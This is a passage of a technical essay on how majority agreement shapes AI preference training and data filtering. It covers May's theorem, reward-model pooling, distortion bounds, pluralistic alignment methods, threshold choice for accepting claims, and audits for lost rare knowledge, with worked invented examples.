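Majority rule can also be defended as fair, whether or not any answer is correct. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that when there are two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that always meets three conditions:

- **Anonymity.** If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
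- **Positive responsiveness.** If A is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards A, A wins.

Giving an expert two votes breaks the first condition. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change an existing policy breaks the second, because it favours that policy.

May's theorem does not account for how strongly people feel. It also takes the list of voters as given, but a developer usually counts the votes of hired annotators, who may not be the people the system affects.

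The theorem also assumes that the group needs one result. The family does, because the grandmother either hears the news or doesn't. But a chatbot has millions of separate conversations, and fairness between voters does not require it to give the majority's answer in all of them.

### How preference training turns a majority into uniformity

Preference training can nevertheless push a model towards giving nearly everyone the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person picks A is

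e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

This equals 0.7 when A's lead, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

The developer then trains the policy, the model that writes the answers, to get a high average reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. If the penalty has weight c, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/c). If the starting odds are even, they become (0.7/0.3)^(1/c). The policy then gives A 70% of the time with a weight of 1, and 99.98% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

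| Annotators who prefer A | Policy gives A, weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

These figures describe the end point of training, so a developer who stops early will see a smaller effect.

Giving A almost every time makes sense if everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by accident. The Bradley-Terry model assumes something like this, because it uses one set of scores for everybody. But the votes would look the same if 70% of people always wanted A and 30% always wanted B. In that case, the policy would give the 30% the answer they don't want nearly every time.

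### What pooled comparisons hide

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the person's income. Its example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Preference training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

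Suppose 80% of students lose one point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain ten points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, a pooled reward model ranks them by **Borda count**, an answer's average chance of beating the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction if hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same random way. But no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

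Giving more weight to strong preferences is not always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People can also exaggerate, and even under Borda count, annotators can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Their own method gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, which can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. Developers can treat a low figure like this as a sign that the annotators were not all applying the same standard.

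A developer can also judge each answer by the low end of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. One version of this cautious method reduced that to 13.4% and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. But the same caution could suppress a defensible minority view that other annotators strongly dislike.

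### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what pooling can cost. They define **distortion** as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a parameter β describes how reliably people choose the answer they like more. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

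(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, people choose an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.5.

Their proof uses a minority with strong preferences. For example, suppose 9% of users value one answer at 1 and everyone else values it at 0. The other 91% value every other answer at 0.04, and the minority values those answers at 0. With β at 5, the minority almost always chooses its favourite, while the majority chooses against it only 55% of the time. Every comparison therefore splits about evenly, and no method can tell which answer the minority favours, even though that answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.09 and the others give 0.036.

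Ordinary preference training can do much worse than this limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The reward model mostly fits the pairs that people compare often, so it can rank a rarely compared pair incorrectly. Nash learning from human feedback instead searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the limit.

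That guarantee applies to the average user and doesn't protect minorities. In the 70/30 example, Nash learning without a penalty would give A every time. Collecting several comparisons from each person might help more, because a suitable method could then look for people whose choices follow the same pattern. Neither ordinary preference training nor Nash learning does this.

### When near-copies change the winner

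Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose annotators compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Half rank the topics in that order, 30% prefer art, then food, then romance, and 20% prefer food, then romance, then art. The developer then adds a second food description almost identical to the first.

| Topic | Average win rate with one food description | With two |
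|---|---|---|
| Romance | 60% | 57% |
| Art | 55% | 63% |
| Food | 35% | 40% |

Art overtakes romance, although nobody's preferences have changed. Art does well against food, and that comparison now counts twice.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar reversal in an experiment where GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators with different tastes. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. The researchers propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. With this correction, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards.

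Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. Their correction also needs a good measure of similarity. A poor one might treat two answers as copies because they share most of their words, even if they express opposite values.

### Whose views models express

Researchers often measure a model's views by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with people's answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used sets of questions. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) used GlobalOpinionQA to compare models before and after post-training.

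In every comparison on those questions, the post-trained model was further from the human answers. For Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means an identical spread of answers. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was only 0.26. The post-trained models' answers were also less varied, as we would expect from the 70/30 example. These models are now very old, and newer ones may behave differently.

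In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are when a question has many good ones. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and compared the answers using lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

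In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same question will look similar even if they express different ideas. They found that 20 to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

They also repeated its best-known test, asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

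Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, so we do not know whether models are more uniform than a crowd of human writers. Agreement about metaphors is also weak evidence of agreement about values.

Jiang and colleagues have more direct evidence about preference training. They collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when people disagreed. Part of this drop may be statistical, since an average is less precise when the ratings vary more. Developers should still be wary of using a reward model to settle the questions that divide people most.

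### Protecting the worst-off group

One alternative is to train a model for the group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first shows how a single reward model fails a minority. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
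|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority was only twice as large, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss.

The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps. Finally, it trains the policy in rounds, each time improving the policy's score with whichever group is currently worst off.

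On one task, the minority preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% after ordinary training on the 10:1 data. The majority's figure was slightly higher too, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%. The evidence is limited because the test used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 was also the judge.

A minority is easier to protect when one answer can please everyone. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the method produced reviews that were both positive and short. But no answer to the family's question would satisfy all six members.

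If preferences really conflict, a rule that considers only the worst-off group can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Suppose answer A gives a satisfaction of 0.9 to 99% of users and 0.2 to the other 1%, while answer B gives everyone 0.3. The rule chooses B, although the average is 0.30 for B and 0.89 for A. The rule also has to compare satisfaction between groups, and pairwise choices do not show whether 0.3 is the same level of satisfaction in each group.

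A developer can choose a compromise between the average and the worst-off group. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for the overall score of n people with satisfactions u₁ to uₙ:

((u₁^(1−a) + … + uₙ^(1−a)) / n)^(1/(1−a)).

When a is 0, this is the ordinary average. As a grows, it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off person. In the example above, when a is 5, answer A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.30. If the two groups were the same size, A would score 0.24 and B would score 0.30. Someone still has to choose a, which is itself a value judgement.

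### Giving different people different answers

Many conflicts disappear if people don't all need the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values a different answer and places no value on the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average satisfaction of 0.5, while one that recognises the types can give 1.

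Their method trains one policy that accounts for the groups each user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the satisfaction that its own best fixed mix of coffees would have given, instead of 78%.

The developer must list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. To get the same guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of users also needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%. If group membership does not predict what people want, adapting to groups does not improve the worst case.

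Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect a range of values. The table applies them to the question of a family member who asks whether to tell the grandmother.

| Approach | Response | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Explains both views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from the values the person has stated | The model may rely on a stereotype |
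| Distributional pluralism | Recommends sparing her in about two thirds of conversations | The advice a person gets depends on chance |

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. This approach suits advice on contested questions, but it can create false balance when one view has much better support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

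They also suggest that developers could identify reasonable views by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. That would bring back the agreement threshold and again lose views that few people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by defining the range of views by their relevance or defensibility, not necessarily by how common they are. It also warns that a model may respond to a stated perspective without representing it faithfully. For example, a model that changes its answer when told the user is Catholic may only be repeating a cliché about Catholics.

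Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating surveys. It is less suitable for giving advice, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present the range of views by itself. An earlier system instead collected comments from models trained on different communities and had another model summarise them.

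### Statements that most people can accept

A model can also help people look for a position they share. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that takes the written opinions of a small group and drafts statements the group's members are likely to endorse. Participants preferred the model's statements to the opinions that individual people had written.

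The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, adds a round of criticism in which participants comment on a draft and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. Successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position.

This preserves more of a minority's view than a vote does, but people may endorse a statement because it is vague. All six members of the family might accept "We should treat her with honesty and kindness" and still disagree about whether to tell her. A developer who trains a model on such statements should therefore keep the original opinions and any remaining objections alongside them.

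### Which minority values to keep

None of these methods can determine which values deserve protection. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude answers for reasons such as safety, but do not try to settle whose values a system should follow.

Asking who bears the consequences of a view is more useful than counting its supporters. A view held by 2% of people might be a small religion's rule about burial or a wish to see another group humiliated. Giving someone recipes for an unusual religious diet imposes nothing on anyone else, but helping someone humiliate a colleague harms the colleague. This test will not settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as harm, and some believe that private conduct can harm a whole community.

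How much each person stands to gain or lose also matters. A wealthy student loses a few seconds by reading about a grant, but a poor student who never hears about it could miss the chance to go to college. A developer can check what is at stake without relying on how strongly people say they feel, for example by looking up how much the grant pays.

Even under majority rule, a developer also has to decide whose judgements count when it chooses the annotators for a vote, the groups for an adaptive model, or the range of views a model may present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Estlund's argument that people excluded from a decision could rightfully object to being ruled by others unless there is very strong proof of their incompetence. By analogy, a developer that excludes a view should publish its reasons so that people who hold it can challenge them.

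Adapting to each user also has a drawback. Suppose two neighbours are arguing about a hedge, and each asks the same chatbot who is right. If it prioritises privacy when answering one and sunlight when answering the other, it may tell both that they are right. Each answer may be defensible, but the neighbours have no common standard for settling the dispute. A rule against insults would be equally useless if it changed with every reader, because nobody could know in advance what they were allowed to write.

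Adaptation is therefore safest for personal matters, such as what to cook or how to word a condolence letter. On contested public questions, a model can explain the main views and the support for each. When people must live under the same rule, a majority vote among those it affects is a fair way to choose it. The developer can still publish the minority's reasons so that people can reconsider the rule later.

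## How to set the agreement threshold and check what was lost

A developer who decides to require agreement still has to choose how much to require, for which claims, and what to do with the claims that fall short. The work is easiest in this order:

1. Sort the questions by the kind of minority they put at risk.
2. Group the sources by origin.
3. Estimate competence separately for each topic.
4. Set a threshold for each class of claim.
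5. Decide what happens to rejected claims.
6. Audit the result for lost knowledge.

The audit comes last, but someone has to write its test questions before the filter runs, because people who have seen only the filtered data will not know what is missing.

### Before choosing a threshold

A developer can sort most claims by asking whether any source contradicts them and what evidence would settle the matter. The threshold can be low for uncontradicted claims, such as the village bakery's hours. For disputed facts, such as the time of the train, the developer should look for the timetable before counting how many sources agree.

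For value judgements, such as what to tell the grandmother, the developer should keep the split among annotators instead of applying a threshold. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this in preference training by using several reward models instead of one. For any two answers, the share of reward models that favour the first should match the share of annotators who do.

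Grouping comes second because every later step relies on a count of sources. For a panel of models, the effective number of sources replaces that count.

To estimate competence, the developer checks a separate sample of claims from each topic against evidence other than votes, and records what share is true at each number of independent mentions. Checking 100 claims at each number of mentions estimates that share to within about ten percentage points.

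### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers, with 1,000 rare truths that average two independent mentions each and 1,000 falsehoods that average one. Mentions follow a Poisson distribution, as in the earlier survival calculation. Each mistake carries a penalty of 1, except where a column triples the penalty.

| Threshold | Truths lost | Falsehoods accepted | Total cost | Cost if falsehoods count triple | Cost if lost truths count triple |
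|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 632 | 767 | 2,032 | **1,038** |
| 2 | 406 | 264 | **670** | 1,199 | 1,482 |
| 3 | 677 | 80 | 757 | 918 | 2,110 |
| 4 | 857 | 19 | 876 | **914** | 2,590 |

If lost truths and falsehoods count equally, a threshold of two is best. If lost truths count three times as much, one is best. If falsehoods count three times as much, three is much better than one or two, and four is slightly better still.

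In practice, a developer would not know these totals but could find the same thresholds by checking a sample. The next table sorts the claims by exact number of mentions.

| Mentions | Truths | Falsehoods | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 368 | 42% |
| 2 | 271 | 184 | 60% |
| 3 | 180 | 61 | 74.6% |
| 4 | 90 | 15 | 85% |

If accepting a falsehood does harm F and losing a truth does harm L, accepting a claim is the better choice when its chance of being true is above F/(F + L). That cut-off is 50% if the harms are equal, 75% if accepting a falsehood is three times as harmful as losing a truth, and 25% if losing a truth is three times as harmful. Claims with three mentions fall just short of 75%, so thresholds of three and four lead to almost the same total harm. An imprecise sample matters little in such a case, because accepting and rejecting claims are about equally good when the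 share that is true is close to the cut-off.

The number of falsehoods matters as much as their cost. With 3,000 falsehoods and equal costs, the best threshold would again be four.

Different types of claim therefore need different thresholds. A wrong opening time could waste someone's trip, so one mention may be enough. An invented drug dose could kill someone, so a higher threshold makes sense. Some claims are dangerous both to accept and to lose, such as the only report of a drug's side effect. No threshold works well for those, so a specialist should read them.

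### What copying does to the example

Suppose a second website copies every mention of a falsehood, while nobody copies the truths. A developer who counts documents will find at least two for every falsehood that anyone mentions. A threshold of two then accepts the same 632 falsehoods as a threshold of one but loses 271 more truths. The total cost is 1,038, compared with 670 without the copying.

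Raising the threshold to three documents reduces the cost only to 941. Accepting everything mentioned at least once has the lowest cost, 767, so the agreement rule has become useless. Counting origins instead of documents restores the original table.

Copying does harm when truths and falsehoods are copied at different rates. A rare truth from a village website probably attracts fewer copies than a rumour, and a developer who hasn't traced the origins can't tell how large the difference is. If every original mention were copied exactly once, copying would be harmless, because a threshold of three documents would accept the same claims as a threshold of two origins.

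### Thresholds for a panel of models

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, July 2026) sets thresholds for models that vote to approve or reject an item. It measures loss as the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items accepted. The weight κ is the ratio of bad items to good ones, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from accepting a bad item to the harm from rejecting a good one. In the invented example, κ is 1, 3 or ⅓.

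Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems, finding bugs in programs, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. In their basic model, each vote depends on a hidden score,

√ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · e,

where W is the same for every voter and e is separate for each. A voter approves if the score falls below a cut-off. The larger ρ is, the more the voters err together, and ρ can differ between good and bad items. The full version also gives each model its own approval rates and each pair its own correlation.

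They fitted the full version on half the items and tested its thresholds on the other half, with κ between 0.25 and 4.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and accuracy, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, accuracy and measured dependence | 50.77 |

The last method cut the loss by about 16% compared with a majority vote. Modelling dependence accounted for only 18% of that improvement, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. The rest came from considering accuracy and how harmful each kind of error is. A majority vote ignores differences in harm, so it was bound to do badly when some errors were worse than others. A developer with little time should therefore work out how harmful each kind of error is first and model dependence later.

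The model also implies that if voters err together more on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by a large majority, because something may have misled them all. Li and Hai tested their thresholds only on items from the same four benchmarks, so a developer would need checked items from the intended task.

Researchers who use models to select papers for a literature review usually consider missing a relevant paper worse than accepting an irrelevant one. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) chose a rule that accepted a paper if at least three of five strong model configurations voted for it, or at least four of a second group of ten. On their test papers, this rule found every relevant paper, but only 27.5% of the papers it accepted were relevant. Accepting fewer papers, and finding only 98% of the relevant ones, would have raised that figure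 to 41.1%. The low figure was tolerable because people read every accepted paper, and the models had still cut the reading by about 90%.

### Alternatives to deletion

A developer can reject a claim for one purpose and still keep it, although the discussion so far has treated rejected claims as lost. For example, a developer might record that a bakery closes on Tuesday afternoons, that the only source is the bakery's website, and that nothing contradicts the claim. A system can then begin its answer with "according to the bakery's website", so the user can judge how far to trust the answer.

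The same caution applies to rejecting a whole source. In *ALIVE*, Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026) separate a warning, which temporarily reduces how much a system uses an annotator, from permanent exclusion, which requires much stronger statistical evidence. They replayed the labels that 39 people had given to 108 yes-or-no tasks. In every replay, a rule that excluded people at the first warning removed at least one person whose rate of disagreement did not justify it. The rule that required stronger evidence removed nobody, not even the 16 people who did disagree unusually often.

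Both rules measure disagreement with the majority, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a correct expert in the minority can look like an outlier. The majority in this dataset was right only 75.9% of the time, while Dawid and Skene's method of weighting annotators was right 88.9% of the time. Excluding everyone who often disagreed with the majority could have removed some of the better annotators.

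Abstention suits questions on which a wrong answer is worse than none. It also withholds some right answers, but a developer can limit how many. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that can veto a model's answer but not change it. The threshold for a veto depends on how many previously correct answers it would veto on a separate set of images. With a single limit for all questions, most of the withheld right answers could still be in one dialect, so each group the developer wants to protect needs its own limit.

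Specialists can recognise correct claims that counting agreement cannot identify, but their time is scarce. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement among models to decide where experts should focus when revising labelling instructions. This misses errors that all the models share, so the experts should also see a random sample of unanimous answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a human review, having two people review each case blind, and reporting how often they overturn the original label. A high rate of overturned rejections suggests that the threshold is too strict.

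### Returning a short list

When fewer than half the sources are reliable, a system can return several answers instead of one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant analysed this approach, called **list-decodable learning**, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). In their setting, a share α of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything, including data designed to mislead.

If a quarter of the data is genuine, the other three quarters can imitate three more sets of genuine data, each with a different average. The data alone cannot reveal which of the four averages is right, but a method can return all four. In general, each candidate needs the support of roughly a share α of the data, so there is room for only about 1/α of them. Charikar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of estimation problems, a list of at most

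1 / ((1 − ε)α)

candidates is enough for one of them to be close to the truth. The developer can choose any ε up to ½. A smaller ε gives a shorter list, but the best candidate may be further off. When α is 0.25, the list has at most four entries if ε is 0.1 and at most eight if ε is 0.5. For estimating an average, one candidate is enough once α reaches 0.51.

Someone then has to choose from the list, and a few verified data points can be enough to do it. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so ten carefully checked measurements may be more useful than thousands of additional unchecked ones.

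The length of a list limits its accuracy. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) worked out this trade-off in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* for data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions. Halving the permitted error raises the necessary length to roughly its fourth power, so a list of 10 becomes one of 10,000.

These theorems concern averages and similar quantities, but a simple version of the idea also works for isolated facts. A system can return every answer that at least a tenth of the sources support, so it never returns more than ten. Of the ten pages about the morning train, one lists 8:05 and nine list 8:15, so the user would see both times even if nobody had noticed the copying. The system would still omit any answer supported by less than a tenth of the sources.

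### Testing what the model still knows

Readers' complaints often reveal false claims that the threshold let through, but users never see the true claims it rejected, so the developer has to look for those.

The most direct test uses questions that specialists and native speakers wrote before filtering. Translated questions are a poor substitute because they tend to miss local knowledge, so *MSQA* (2026) drew its 1,064 factual questions in 11 language groups from native sources. Natively written tests can also contain little local knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports that culture-specific questions made up 97.8% of one natively written test but only 14.3% of another, less than the 27.8% in a widely used translated test.

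A test can also apply the same agreement rule that it is supposed to check. Native speakers reviewed every question for *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), and the team revised or removed any on which the reviewers disagreed. The question writers also had instructions to avoid regional variation that would make several answers valid. This suits a test with one right answer per question, but such a test cannot show that a filter has removed a regional custom. An audit needs a separate set of disputed questions that accept every defensible answer, though it will still miss anything its writers did not think to ask about.

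Developers should report the results separately for each dialect, region and subject, because an average can hide a concentrated problem. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) gives an example. Its team had filtered out 6,113 exam questions that referred to missing figures and believed they had solved the problem. The overall scores didn't reveal otherwise, but a review of all 148 subjects led the team to withdraw another 2,180 questions, with the most in dentistry, electronics and radiology.

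Small groups give imprecise results. If a model answers 30 of 50 questions about a dialect correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Reporting by group also misses losses in any group that nobody thought to list.

### Counting right answers that turned wrong

Gains can also hide losses within a group, as they did for the problems on which the model got worse during training on majority answers. Comparing a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data, question by question, can reveal these losses. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) call a question that an old model answers correctly and its replacement gets wrong a "negative flip". The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers lost this way.

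Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, show why the count is worth making. They trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

Some flips happen by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will be right on the first attempt and wrong on the second 24% of the time, even if the model has not changed. Asking each question many times and comparing how often each model is right reduces this noise.

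A more serious limitation is that negative flips can only reveal the loss of facts that a model learned from the unfiltered data. Developers usually test filters on small models to save money, and a small model may not learn the rarest facts even from the unfiltered data. There would then be no negative flips on those facts, even if the filter had deleted all of them.

### Sampling the rejected claims

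The developer can avoid that limitation by reading a random sample of what the filter rejected. In the invented example, a threshold of two rejects 639 claims that appear only once, and 42% of them are true. Checking a random 100 of these would be enough to reveal the loss.

Real piles of rejected material usually contain far fewer truths, so the sample has to be larger. Zabaleta and Lin's models rejected 36,816 papers, and a check of 500 found two relevant ones, or 0.4%. Zabaleta and Lin describe this rate as low, but it implies about 147 relevant papers in the whole pile, compared with the 1,819 that the project found. Because the estimate rests on two papers, the true number could be from about 18 to 530.

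The rule had found every relevant paper in its test set, but the papers that people had labelled at the start included only 52 relevant ones. A rule that misses one relevant paper in twenty on average could still find all 52.

Finding no true claims in a sample of rejected ones is also weaker evidence than it seems. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n rejected claims contains no true ones, the share of true claims among all those rejected could still be as high as 3/n. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, checked 60 papers that a model had rejected with medium confidence, and none proved relevant. Nine of them had looked promising enough to make the team uneasy, so they checked the rest of the medium-confidence rejections and recovered 12 relevant papers.

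Lawyers who search large collections of documents call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. That margin is too wide for rare knowledge, since 2% of Zabaleta and Lin's pile would be more than 700 papers. A sample of that size would also contain only two or three texts in a dialect that made up 0.1% of the pile. The developer should draw a separate sample for each group that matters and have someone who knows the dialect or subject read it, because other readers may mistake a rare truth for an error.

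In the invented example, no source mentions 135 of the truths, so no sample of rejected claims can include them. To recover them, the developer has to ask the people who know them.
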